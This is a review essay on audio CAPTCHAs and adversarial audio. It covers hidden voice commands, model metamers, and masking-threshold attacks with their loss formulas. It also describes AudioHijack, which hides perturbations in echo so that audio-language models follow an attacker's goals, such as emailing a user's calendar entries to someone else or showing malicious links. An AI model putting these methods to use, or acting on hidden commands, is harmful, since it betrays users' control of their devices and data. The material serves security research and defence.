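The designers of an earlier CAPTCHA built such attacks themselves. In *Attacking and Defending Behind a Psychoacoustics-Based CAPTCHA*, Huang, Wu and colleagues propose a system in which the user listens for a short cue mixed into background music and responds as soon as it plays. The researchers tried to break the system in two ways, by comparing the recording with a copy of the cue and by using software that detects sound events. They then altered the phase of the cue to counter the first attack and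 added an audio watermark to counter the second.

A site could make the table less useful by letting the answer depend on a sound's settings as well as its class. For example, it could mix gaps of 2 milliseconds with gaps of 50, or small glides with large ones. A solver would then need to know the human thresholds. The gain would probably be modest, because a solver could learn the thresholds from textbooks or data, and human listeners would disagree about sounds close to them.

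### People with good ears, or good headphones

Unlike in most hearing tests, better hearing can lower a person's score in YINGCHEN. Someone who hears the very low tone or the very quiet noise will count it and fail.

Volume alone could cause this. If a listener plays the clear noises at 65 dB, the quiet ones are between −3 and 0 dB, at or below the limit of hearing. If the clear noises play at 80 dB, the quiet ones are at 12 to 15 dB, which a young person in a silent room might well notice. Headphones with strong bass could make the 23 Hz tone audible too. So could a cheap loudspeaker, because small speakers often distort strong low tones and add higher frequencies that are easier to hear.

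The tiny gap carries a similar risk, because people differ in how short a gap they can hear. In *Relating age and hearing loss to monaural, bilateral, and binaural temporal sensitivity*, younger listeners could discriminate gaps of about 1.1 to 1.3 milliseconds between short tone bursts, while older ones needed 2.6 to 2.8. In *Within- and across-frequency temporal processing and speech perception in cochlear implant users*, all the listeners with normal hearing detected a gap of 2 milliseconds, the shortest in the test, as did most of the implanted ears. By these figures, some users would notice the CAPTCHA's longer gaps. But they could notice a brief flaw in the noise and still count one noise, as the pilot result of 90% suggests most people would.

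On HIPI, the small glide is the most likely problem for people with a trained ear. *Effects of Musical Training and Hearing Loss on Fundamental Frequency Discrimination* found that musicians told pitches apart better than non-musicians, including among listeners with hearing loss. A violinist who correctly hears the tone rise by a quarter of a semitone may answer R, and the site would treat them as a bot.

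How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random or belong to particular people. If they were random, the pilot rates would predict a YINGCHEN pass rate of only about 53% for the example above:

0.90³ × 0.95² × 0.90² ≈ 0.53

The three factors are for the three low tones, the two quiet noises and the two gaps. For HIPI, the same reasoning gives 0.875^4 ≈ 59%. People actually passed 90% and 78% of the time. The pilot may have underestimated the pass rates, but the results would also fit if most people miss every hidden sound and a few, with unusual ears or equipment, notice them repeatedly.

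The overlap between the two tests supports this, because failures seem to cluster in the same people. Of the 50 people, 38 passed both tests, seven passed only YINGCHEN, one passed only HIPI and four failed both. Four of the five people who failed YINGCHEN therefore also failed HIPI. If the failures were unrelated, only about one of the five would have failed both, and an overlap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. However, some of those four may just have misunderstood the instructions or paid little attention.

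A second attempt helps people whose headphones reproduce 23 Hz less than the average pass rate suggests. If errors were random, someone who passes 90% of the time would almost certainly pass within two tries. But these people will keep hearing the tone, and keep failing, until they change headphones or work out that the accepted answer is wrong. The instruction is only to "determine the number of segments separated by silent intervals", and a careful user who does that is rejected.

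Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to people whose hearing was poorly represented in the study. Only three of the 50 participants were 55 or older. Audio CAPTCHAs exist mainly for blind people, but the published demographics cover age, gender, country and race, not eyesight. Hearing loss often wouldn't matter on YINGCHEN, since it tends to hide the same sounds that everyone else misses. It could be a greater problem on HIPI, where a user who has trouble with high frequencies might not hear the small glide at all and would then have only three sounds to label.

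Some users may also find the glissando unpleasant. Vernooij, Orcalli and colleagues (2016), in *Listening to the Shepard-Risset Glissando*, played a plain falling version to 73 volunteers for 90 seconds. 89% didn't like it, and 16 volunteers said it disturbed their sense of balance, including 14 who felt as if they were falling. The effect should be much weaker in HIPI, which plays each glissando for only 7 seconds, but roughly four in five challenges contain at least one glissando.

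## Noise-like commands that machines recognise as speech

An attacker who wants to control someone's phone needs a sound that the phone transcribes as a command but its owner hears only as noise. This is the opposite of an audio CAPTCHA, which is meant for people to understand and not machines. Researchers built noise-like commands in 2016 and 2019 by keeping the features that recognisers used and distorting much of the rest. Later experiments showed that people could hear more in the 2016 commands than the original tests suggested.

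### Speech rebuilt from a few numbers

Many recognisers of the time reduced each short frame of sound to a list of numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. These describe the broad shape of the spectrum and leave out most of the fine detail. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, calculated 13 of them for every 160 new samples of the waveform. Many different waveforms therefore produce the same coefficients, and Sphinx could not tell them apart.

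*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to make noise-like commands that machines recognise as speech. One requires no knowledge of the recogniser's internal workings. Software converted a spoken command into coefficients and then back into sound, which added noise and removed anything the coefficients had not captured. The researchers adjusted how much detail the coefficients kept until they could no longer understand the command but the recogniser still transcribed it.

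The researchers played three such commands to Google's recogniser on two phones, over background noise 15 dB quieter than the commands. Online workers in the United States transcribed the same commands, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcript had the right meaning. The workers could replay the clips and earned a bonus for correct answers, so they had a better chance of understanding the commands than a phone's owner would.

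The other method required complete knowledge of Sphinx. Software converted the text of a command into the sequence of speech sounds that Sphinx had to detect, then searched for audio that Sphinx would recognise as that sequence. It also made each speech sound as short as possible, because duration had little effect on Sphinx's recognition but affects how people hear speech.

| Command | Machine, normal version | Machine, distorted version | People, normal version | People, distorted version |
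|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| Commands built for Sphinx | Not tested | 82% | 74% | 0% |

Across the three Google commands, distortion reduced the recogniser's score from 85% to 60% and people's from 81% to 41%. But "Call 911" failed as a hidden command, because people understood the distorted version more than twice as often as the recogniser did. For the other two commands, people understood 24% of the distorted clips.

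Carlini and colleagues partly blame priming for this failure, because they knew the phrase when they chose the clip. But knowing the phrase should have made the clip sound clearer to them, and they had judged it unintelligible. They also suggest, more convincingly, that Americans need few clues to recognise "call 911" because it is so familiar.

The commands built for Sphinx worked much better. The researchers played one of them 100 times through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone, and Sphinx transcribed it correctly 82 times. Only one of 377 human transcripts had the right meaning, and three-quarters contained no correct words. But the software took about 32 hours to produce that command, and tailored it to one loudspeaker and one recogniser.

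In another test, workers heard a distorted phrase between two phrases in an ordinary human voice. Only 24% tried to transcribe the distorted one, and the researchers concluded that most workers "believed our audio was not speech". But workers might also have left out the phrase because they couldn't understand it, even if they thought it was speech.

### The same spectrum from a different waveform

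Three years later, in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) looked for a single method that would work on many recognisers. Their attack altered the waveform but left the strength of each frequency nearly unchanged. Abdullah later worked on Yeehaw Junction, the CAPTCHA that instead removes and clips parts of the spectrum.

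For each frequency in a frame, the Fourier transform gives two numbers, a and b. Together they determine the strength of the tone at that frequency, called its magnitude, and its phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it starts. The magnitude is

magnitude = √(a² + b²)

The magnitude is 5 if a is 3 and b is 4, and also if a is 5 and b is 0. Most recognisers calculate the magnitudes and discard the phases, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

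One way to change the phases is to cut a recording into very short pieces and play each piece backwards. Reversing a piece doesn't change its magnitudes, but the waveform now jumps where two pieces meet, and listeners hear the jumps as noise. The recogniser's features change slightly because its frames don't line up with the pieces. The researchers also tried random phases, faster speech, and loud high tones that a recogniser filters out before analysing the sound.

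The researchers tested ten speech recognisers and two systems that identify speakers by voice. Seven of the twelve were commercial. For every phrase they tried on a recogniser, they found at least one distorted version that it transcribed perfectly. They report this as a 100% success rate, which counts phrases rather than individual clips. In one set of distorted clips, about 80% worked.

The researchers then chose the most distorted versions that still worked and played them through a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from a microphone. Six recognisers transcribed 20 of 24 clips correctly, and a seventh, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, transcribed all 15 of its clips. One of the six failed on every clip until the researchers used milder distortion.

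Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test, so there are no matching figures for people. They considered online tests unreliable because listeners differ in age, first language, hearing and equipment, and they thought a small study of their own would be anecdotal. They relied instead on published findings about hearing, such as the difficulty people have with irregular sounds.

Researchers can use those findings to predict that a distortion will make speech harder to understand, but not that nobody will understand a particular clip. In the experiments that Adolfi and colleagues used for comparison, people understood speech almost perfectly when pieces of up to 50 milliseconds were reversed. That result may not apply to the attack, which used much shorter pieces and so created more joins and more noise. Lepori and Firestone nevertheless mention the 2019 clips as an example of attacks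 that sound like speech. The claim that people could not understand the clips therefore has little support, although the machine results are well supported for the systems of the time.

### Whether current systems have the same weakness

The figures from 2016 and 2019 are weak evidence of whether those clips would work today. Sphinx used statistical methods that neural networks have since replaced, and companies have retrained their commercial recognisers many times. A newer recogniser might transcribe the old clips more accurately, because it has learned from noisier recordings, or it might output nothing.

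A typical recogniser starts from a spectrogram that doesn't include phase, so different waveforms can still give it similar input. Retraining the rest of the network can't restore the phase.

Most distortion is no use to an attacker, because it impairs speech recognition by machines at least as much as by people. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* compared recognisers with Arabic-speaking listeners and found that the recognisers came close to human accuracy in moderate noise, but their accuracy fell more steeply as conditions worsened. A hidden command must be harder for people to understand than for machines, so its distortion has to target information that the machine discards.

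Machines still understand some distorted speech better than people do. In the 2026 retest by Bao and colleagues, the best audio-language models passed Yeehaw Junction more often than people did. Nobody designed those sounds as commands, but they show that a current model can sometimes recognise words in audio that most people can't follow.

A device could try to detect distorted commands before acting on them. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier that detected their own attacks with 99.8% accuracy, though an attacker who knew about it could look for sounds that it missed. Filtering out noise is less promising, because a standard program that separates speech from silence and noise located the speech in all 36 of the clips that Abdullah and colleagues ran through it.

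### Five easier tests

Lepori and Firestone suspected that transcription was too hard a test of what people heard in the 2016 commands. They used the original code to make new commands for Sphinx and chose the version that was supposed to be completely unintelligible. They preregistered five experiments, each with a different group of 100 online participants. On average, 77% of participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality, and including the others would not have changed any main conclusion.

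| Task | Average score (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains English, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains English | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options shown only after the clip has finished | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

In the first task, participants heard 54 pairs of clips. The phrases were familiar, such as "laughter is the best medicine", but participants did not know which to expect. Reversing a clip keeps its length, loudness and range of frequencies, so they could not use those as clues. About 93% of participants were right more often than wrong. Another group scored 68.9% on the five clips that Carlini and colleagues had made, so the result does not depend on the new recordings.

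These scores don't show that anyone understood any words. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and a reversed clip does the opposite, so a listener could choose the right clip from this difference alone. The second task has the same weakness.

The word-completion tasks address this. For example, participants heard a distorted "It is no use crying over spilled" and chose between "milk" and "medicine". Each last word appeared once as the right answer and once as the wrong one, so neither option was a better guess. Lepori and Firestone used the 20 phrases that people had found easiest to classify in the second task, which probably raised the scores.

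The answer options might have helped participants. Someone who sees "medicine" could think of "laughter is the best medicine", replay the clip and then hear those words in it, much as people do with sine-wave speech after a hint. In the fourth task, the options therefore appeared only after the clip had finished. Participants who answered without replaying it, and so never heard it with a hint, were right 69.8% of the time. This figure could be a little high, because people may have replayed the clips they found hardest, but it rules out the hint as the main explanation for their accuracy.

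A single word such as "crying" is enough to complete some of these phrases, but the sums required participants to hear more. Each was a distorted question such as "six minus two", drawn from 110 possible questions, with two possible answers. Participants could still have benefited from hearing only part of a question. For example, someone who heard only "minus" might sensibly choose the smaller answer. But on questions where that strategy gives the wrong answer, participants scored 67.8%, slightly higher than the overall average.

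Lepori and Firestone go slightly too far in concluding that participants must have understood essentially every word. Someone who heard "six" and "two" but missed the word between them would know that the answer was 4 or 8, and usually only one of those was among the choices. Still, participants needed to hear both numbers, which is a lot to get from a sound that others had described as unintelligible noise.

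The scores are far from perfect. Suppose that a participant either understands a clip and answers correctly or doesn't and guesses. If c is the share of correct answers, the share of clips understood is

2c − 1

This gives 2 × 0.646 − 1 ≈ 29% for the sums and 35% for the first word-completion task. These figures are rough because people can also understand part of a clip. They suggest that most listeners still could not understand most of the distorted clips.

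### Why transcription gives a lower figure

To check that the new commands were as hard as the old ones, Lepori and Firestone asked further groups to transcribe a sample of them. People who could play each clip only once got 0.6% completely right, and those who could replay the clips got none right. Both groups who heard ordinary synthetic speech scored at least 97%. Transcription therefore gave a result of about 0% for the noise-like commands, while the other test of the same kind of sound gave about 30%.

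Part of the difference comes from scoring, which counts a transcript as wrong even if it contains most of the phrase. A phone's owner who made out only "911" in a burst of noise would fail the transcription test but would know what the phone was about to do.

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because three-quarters of the transcripts in the 2016 study contained no correct word. People also have to decide what is worth writing down, and someone who half hears "milk" may leave the box empty or write a word that seems more likely. The same faint impression is enough to choose between "milk" and "medicine". The limited choice also narrows what the listener has to consider, from any English sentence to two words or, for the sums, ten digits and two operations.

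Psychologists have long known that people can use information they don't report. Lepori and Firestone give the example of people who can't say where a swinging ball will go when released but can place a cup to catch it. This underreporting is especially likely to distort comparisons with machines, because software outputs its best guess every time, while a person may not report a guess they're unsure of.

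Transcription is a reasonable test of security if the owner needs to know exactly what a command said, but the easier tests are more relevant if the owner only needs to notice that someone is giving the phone instructions. However, participants in those tests knew that "a robot has hidden English messages" in the clips and listened for them. Someone cooking dinner has no such warning and might ignore a short burst of noise that an attentive listener would recognise as speech, so the experiments probably overestimate how often a victim would notice a command.

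### Sounds that match a word inside a network

Carlini and colleagues searched for sounds with the features that one recogniser needed. Hearing researchers use a similar search to find out which differences between sounds a neural network discards. They call the sounds it produces model metamers, a term from colour research, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to image and sound networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) followed with a larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

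A network processes a sound in stages, and each stage produces a set of numbers called activations. To make a metamer, the researchers record the activations that a real word produces at one stage. They then start with white noise and change it step by step to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of activations for the word, A′ is the list for the changing noise, and the vertical bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. The network itself stays fixed. After 24,000 steps the two lists are almost the same. Nothing in the procedure encourages the sound to resemble speech, except in the ways that the network's activations require.

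Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network identified it and the original recording as the same word. The metamer's activations also had to match the original's more closely than activations matched within a million random pairs of recordings.

If two sounds produce identical activations at one stage of a network, no later stage can distinguish them. Losing some differences this way is useful, because a recogniser should output "water" whoever says it and however quickly. People also disregard many differences between recordings when they identify words. If a network disregards only those differences, its metamers should still sound like the right word to people, even if the voice sounds different.

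### What people heard in the metamers

The researchers tested two speech networks with different designs. Both used a fixed model of the cochlea to convert sound into a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram, and had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty people did the same task online, typing their choice from 793 words. Random guesses would be right about 0.1% of the time. In earlier laboratory tests, people had identified the word in about 86% of ordinary clips, and the online participants did about as well.

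Metamers from the early stages of both networks stayed close to the original recordings, and people could recognise them, but people's ability to recognise them fell sharply after those stages. Metamers from the late stages sounded like noise, and people nearly always misidentified them, although the networks still gave the right word. So by the late stages, the networks had discarded information that people need to recognise speech, and their output depended on features that alone are not enough for people to recognise it.

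As in Lepori and Firestone's experiments, how well listeners appear to recognise the sounds depends on the task. Choosing one word from 793 is easier than free transcription but much harder than choosing between two. Some listeners might have been able to tell a late-stage metamer of "water" from one of "paper" if those had been the only options. The gap between people and networks is real, but a more sensitive test could make it look somewhat smaller.

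People might also have individual quirks of this kind. Nobody can make metamers for a particular person's brain, because that would require measuring and controlling its activity in far more detail than is now possible. Feather and colleagues think recognition can work without such quirks, because changes to a network's training or design greatly reduced them.

### Training on the network's own errors

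The most effective of these changes was adversarial training. At each training step, software computes an adversarial perturbation of the input, and the network learns to give the right answer despite it. This is usually meant to protect the network from changes that alter its answer but that people can't hear. Metamers are the opposite mismatch, because the network's answer stays the same while people hear something completely different, so adversarial training was not guaranteed to help with them.

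When the researchers added the perturbations to the waveform during training, people recognised the resulting metamers better in four of five comparisons, and the fifth showed no clear change. Adding the perturbations to the cochleagram improved recognition more in both networks. Random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit, so noisier training data alone doesn't explain the improvement. People still failed to recognise many metamers from the late stages.

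Adversarially trained speech networks resisted attack better than ordinary ones and had more recognisable metamers, but among the adversarially trained networks there was no obvious relation between the two. A developer therefore can't assume that a recogniser that resists small perturbations will also reject noise-like commands, and would need to test for that separately.

### Why noise-like commands are possible

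Training a recogniser on recorded speech does little to stop it from giving the same transcript to a spoken phrase and to sounds that no person would accept as that phrase. Metamers show how different from speech these sounds can be. An attacker can search such sounds for one that people find hard to understand.

This also explains why the two methods of 2016 had different results. Carlini and colleagues first used their knowledge of Sphinx to match the coefficients of a recorded command more precisely, but people understood the result no less often than before. The improvement came when they matched only the sequence of speech sounds, which Sphinx computes at a later stage. More kinds of audio can produce the same sequence than the same coefficients, so the software could generate audio that was less like ordinary speech. Metamers matched at later stages become unrecognisable for the same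 reason.

Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks often failed on the same metamers as people did, and they usually recognised the ones that people recognised well. Different networks therefore discard different information, and much of what makes a late-stage metamer sound like noise is particular to the network that produced it.

A command built from the inner workings of one recogniser should therefore fail on most others. The 2019 attack avoided this problem by exploiting the loss of phase at the first step, which nearly all recognisers shared. Metamers from one of the ordinary speech networks also transferred to other networks better than those from a comparable image network, perhaps because all the speech networks had the same artificial cochlea.

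An attacker could instead search for a sound that satisfies several recognisers at once, but people might then understand it more easily. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tried the equivalent with images. Matching several convolutional networks together made the late-stage metamers look more natural, and other networks could recognise them. The study relied on software and did not test human viewers, and a group of ordinary transformer networks did not show the same improvement. We don't yet know whether sound behaves this way, but the result fits the experience of CAPTCHA designers, who found that distortions that defeated many recognisers usually defeated people too.

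### Later work on sound

Ordinary recordings can hide these differences between networks. In the 2023 study, networks with more recognisable metamers were no better at predicting how people's auditory cortex responded to natural sounds (the correlation was −0.06). In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) created sounds for which an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one predicted different brain responses, then played them to people in a brain scanner. The adversarially trained network's predictions were substantially more accurate in every region they tested, although it had shown no such advantage with natural sounds.

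Adversarial training therefore seems to bring a network closer to human hearing in more than its choice of word. It also means that a recogniser can match people closely on everyday recordings and still respond very differently from them to deliberately designed sounds.

Sounds other than speech also have this problem. *From sound to source* compared people with several types of model on everyday sounds, distorted versions of them and mixtures. Models trained on large collections of recordings came closest to people, both in overall scores and in which conditions were difficult. All the models were still less robust than people, and none fully reproduced the human pattern. *Musical Metamerism with Time–Frequency Scattering* (2026) extends metamers to music, using a fixed mathematical description of sound instead of a trained network.

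## Messages hidden under other sounds by masking

A burst of noise may make people suspicious even if they can't understand it. An attacker can avoid this by hiding a command in an ordinary recording, such as a song. In 2018 and 2019, two research groups hid whole sentences by keeping most of the added sound below the masking threshold, the level below which louder sounds drown it out. Speech recognisers often transcribed these sentences when they received the audio files directly, but playing the sound in a room made the attack much harder. A 2026 attack on audio-language models disguises the added sound as an echo. It works well against the models, but the researchers did not test whether people notice it.

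### Calculating the masking threshold

Simultaneous masking happens between sounds that play at the same time, while in temporal masking a loud sound hides a quieter one just before or after it. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues explain in *Dompteur* (2021) that hearing needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound. A loud sound can hide an earlier quiet one because the brain takes time to process what the ear passes on, but this effect is much weaker.

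MP3 compression uses masking to make files smaller. The encoder accurately stores the parts of the sound that people can hear, and stores the rest coarsely or not at all. It tells them apart with a psychoacoustic model, a set of rules based on listening experiments that estimates the masking threshold.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple version of the calculation. Software cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 128 milliseconds and measures the level at each frequency. It then finds the maskers, which are peaks loud enough for people to hear in a quiet room and stronger than anything else within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear groups frequencies. For example, a 1,000 Hz tone lies at about 8.5 Bark.

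For a masker with a level of L decibels at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at the masker's own frequency is

T = L − 6.025 − 0.275 × b

A tone of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz therefore hides other sounds at that frequency up to about 72 dB. Towards lower frequencies, the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher ones, a masker above 40 dB has a gentler slope, in decibels per Bark:

27 − 0.37 × (L − 40)

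For the 80 dB tone, this is about 12 dB per Bark. The threshold is 45 dB one Bark below the tone, at about 850 Hz, and 59 dB one Bark above it, at about 1,170 Hz. The formula therefore reflects the fact that loud low sounds mask high ones particularly well.

The software repeats this for every masker, then adds the results and the threshold of hearing in quiet as energies. If two maskers each hide sounds up to 40 dB at some frequency, together they hide sounds up to about 43 dB.

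Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, which is cautious because noise masks better than tones do. Their long windows are a weaker point, because a perturbation that fills a whole window can start before a sudden loud syllable, when there is little to mask it. They also assume a fixed playback level, but turning up the volume makes the masker louder along with the perturbation, so volume should matter less here than it does for the very quiet sounds in the YINGCHEN CAPTCHA.

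### Penalising only what people can hear

The attacker wants a perturbation that makes a recogniser output a chosen sentence and also stays below the threshold. Software searches for one by minimising

ℓ = ℓ_net + α × ℓ_mask

Here ℓ_net measures how far the recogniser is from outputting the chosen sentence, ℓ_mask measures how far the perturbation rises above the threshold, and α sets the balance between them. The masking part is

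ℓ_mask = (1/F) × Σ max(0, p(f) − θ(f))

where p(f) is the perturbation's level at frequency f, θ(f) is the masking threshold there, and F is the number of frequencies. Suppose the 80 dB tone is the only masker and the software checks three frequencies:

| Frequency | Threshold | Perturbation | Amount above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 45 dB | 51 dB | 6 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 72 dB | 60 dB | 0 dB |
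| 1,170 Hz | 59 dB | 62 dB | 3 dB |

ℓ_mask = (6 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 3 dB

At 1,000 Hz the perturbation is 12 dB below the threshold. Without the max function, this would count as −12 and the average would be −1 dB, although a listener could hear the perturbation at the other two frequencies. With the max function, making an inaudible part quieter doesn't reduce the loss. The software can reach a loss of zero by reducing the perturbation by 6 dB at 850 Hz and 3 dB at 1,170 Hz, and it can add up to 12 dB at 1,000 Hz to compensate.

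Older attacks limited only how much each sample of the waveform could change, which tends to spread a faint noise over the whole recording, including the pauses. A masked perturbation can have more energy than this noise and still be harder to hear.

### What listeners noticed

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. They used the masking thresholds from MP3 compression to scale down each change to the audio according to how much room was left below the threshold. In one example, Kaldi transcribed an altered recording of a sentence about a Disney building project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

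Keeping the perturbation below the threshold made the attack much harder, so the researchers also let it exceed the threshold by up to 20 or 40 dB. With enough steps, they succeeded in 91 to 98 of 100 attempts, depending on this allowance and whether they used speech or music. A ten-second recording took less than two minutes with the usual number of steps.

They then asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings through headphones in a soundproofed room. The listeners got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and nobody transcribed a hidden sentence. People may hear more than they write down, as Lepori and Firestone's experiments showed. The researchers also played some of the perturbations without the original recordings, and nobody recognised any speech in them, which is better evidence that the hidden words were unintelligible.

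The change itself was often audible. In a second test, 27 listeners compared the altered recordings with the originals and usually rated the originals higher. But they clearly preferred the masked versions to unmasked ones, and they hardly noticed the masked perturbation in one recording of birdsong.

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a neural network speech recogniser from Google, and made it output their chosen sentences for all 1,000 recordings they tried. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

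They recruited 80 people online and compared their masked perturbations with an older, unmasked kind:

| Question and answer | Unaltered speech | Masked perturbation | Unmasked perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this clip contain noise?" Yes | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| "Which clip sounds more natural?" The unaltered one | 50% expected by guessing | 66% | 82% |
| "Are these clips identical?" Yes | 85% | 76% | 24% |

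The first question is closest to a real attack, because a victim usually has no original for comparison. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. People who could compare the two versions noticed something, but not reliably. The masking therefore avoided suspicion in most cases, although calling it "imperceptible" is a slight exaggeration.

### Playing the sound in a room

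Both groups gave the recogniser a digital file, but a voice assistant usually hears sound through the air. Ruhr University Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* gives the example of a song on the radio with a hidden command to buy something. In a room, the microphone receives the direct sound followed by weaker, delayed copies from the walls and furniture:

y(n) = h(0) × x(n) + h(1) × x(n − 1) + h(2) × x(n − 2) + …

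Here x is the sound from the loudspeaker, y is the recording, n is the sample index, and h, the room impulse response, gives the strength of each delayed copy. This operation, called convolution, smears a perturbation that the attacker has fitted to one waveform, and h is different at every position in every room.

An attacker can simulate many rooms and search for a perturbation that works in most of them, but the perturbation has to be stronger. Qin and colleagues' original masked examples never worked in simulated rooms. Their more robust examples worked 63% of the time, but listeners reported noise in every case. Adding masking lowered the success rate to 50%, and listeners still reported noise in 83% of cases, compared with 6% for unaltered speech. These examples did not fully work with a real loudspeaker and microphone.

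In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tested hidden messages in real rooms. They prepared 20 recordings for each setting and played the usable ones five times each, with the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. Without masking, Kaldi could transcribe between two and five of the 20 hidden sentences perfectly, depending on how much echo the simulation had included. With masking, it could transcribe none perfectly at two of the three echo settings and two at the third.

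An attacker could still prepare many recordings and keep the few that work. One unmasked recording worked from outside the room, through an open door. But a listener would be more likely to notice the recordings that could work when played aloud in a room, so these experiments don't show that someone could secretly control a voice assistant by playing an inaudible perturbation through an ordinary loudspeaker.

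### Removing what people cannot hear

If an attacker hides a message below the masking threshold, the recogniser can discard all sound below that threshold. MP3 compression partly does this. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed their masked recordings, Kaldi no longer output the hidden sentence correctly, but it didn't recover the original sentence either. According to Ruhr University Bochum, Kaldi transcribed cleaned-up recordings as accurately as ordinary ones only after it was trained on MP3 files.

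Dompteur, the defence by Eisenhofer and colleagues, removes each part of the sound whose level S at a given time and frequency is too low:

remove if S ≤ H + Φ

H is the hearing threshold, including masking, and Φ is an extra margin in decibels. Dompteur also removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers trained Kaldi from scratch on the filtered sound.

The ordinary version of Kaldi relied partly on sounds that people can't hear. Its word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when the researchers filtered those sounds out. The version trained with the filter had an error rate of 6.1% on filtered speech and 6.3% on unfiltered speech, so it had learned to recognize speech without the inaudible parts.

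An attack that hid its message strictly in those parts failed completely against Dompteur. The researchers then built an adaptive attack that knew the whole system and could put the perturbation wherever it worked. It tried to add the same short command to 50 recordings:

| Filter | Successful attacks | Average level of speech relative to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
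| Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

With Φ at zero, the filter removes only what people can't hear, and the adaptive attack succeeded every time. Its perturbation was about 5 dB stronger than the masked attack's, so it was easier to notice but still quieter than the speech. The filter's strong results come from larger values of Φ, which also remove sounds that people can hear. This made recognition somewhat less accurate, with an error rate of 7.8% on normal speech when Φ was 14 dB.

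Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise that Dompteur forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB row, so it is based on only two successful attacks. The general trend is much better supported, since the noise grew steadily as the margin increased.

In an online test, 355 people rated the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong. They could easily distinguish the attacks on Dompteur from the originals and from masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi. The test included a setting with no extra margin, but it used only six recordings and let people compare each attack with the original.

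Even when the defence works as intended, a person hears static rather than the command. The phone could still carry out the command before its owner worked out what the static meant, or while the owner was in another room. Eisenhofer and colleagues want a recogniser that attackers can fool only with sounds in which people can also understand the hidden message, and describe Dompteur as a first step towards it.

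Filtering would not stop ultrasonic commands, because the microphone itself creates the mismatch between what people and machines hear. Tones at 25,000 and 25,400 Hz are both too high for people to hear, but a microphone picking them up can add a tone at the difference, 400 Hz, to the recording because it does not respond in exact proportion to the pressure. An attacker can use the same distortion to turn a command carried by ultrasound into ordinary speech inside the device. People nearby would not hear the command unless they played back the recording. Schönherr and colleagues point out in *Imperio* that the attacker needs an ultrasound transmitter near the device and has to adjust the signal to its microphone.

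### AudioHijack and artificial echo

Chen and colleagues considered masking unsuitable for attacking audio-language models because a filter can remove a masked perturbation. Their method, AudioHijack, hides the perturbation in echo, which people can hear but rarely find suspicious. It divides a recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and gives each one a slightly different artificial echo, using convolution, the same mathematical operation that describes echo in a real room. The software adjusts these echoes until the model responds as the attacker wants, while penalising any departure from a natural echo.

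In this scenario, a user gives an assistant a recording from somebody else, such as a song or a meeting, and asks a question about it. The attacker has altered the recording but can't see or change the question. The assistant receives the file or audio stream directly, so the sound doesn't have to be played in a room. However, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model or a closely related one.

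An audio-language model's response depends on the user's request as well as the recording. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted each recording using 100 example requests and tested it with 100 others. They also pushed the model to increase its attention weights on the altered recording. These weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. In an experiment on one model, recordings adjusted for a single pair of requests worked with new requests 18% to 65% of the time, while those adjusted for many requests worked at least 77% of the time.

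Both ends of the 79% to 96% range of average success rates come from only three models that can use tools. Making them search the web succeeded 96% of the time on average, and making them email the user's calendar entries to somebody, which takes two steps, succeeded 79% of the time. The other five kinds of misbehaviour, which include refusing a request, giving false information and showing a malicious link, had average success rates of 84% to 94% across all 13 models.

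One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small codebook of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker fewer ways to influence it. Two other token-based models have more than 16,300 tokens each.
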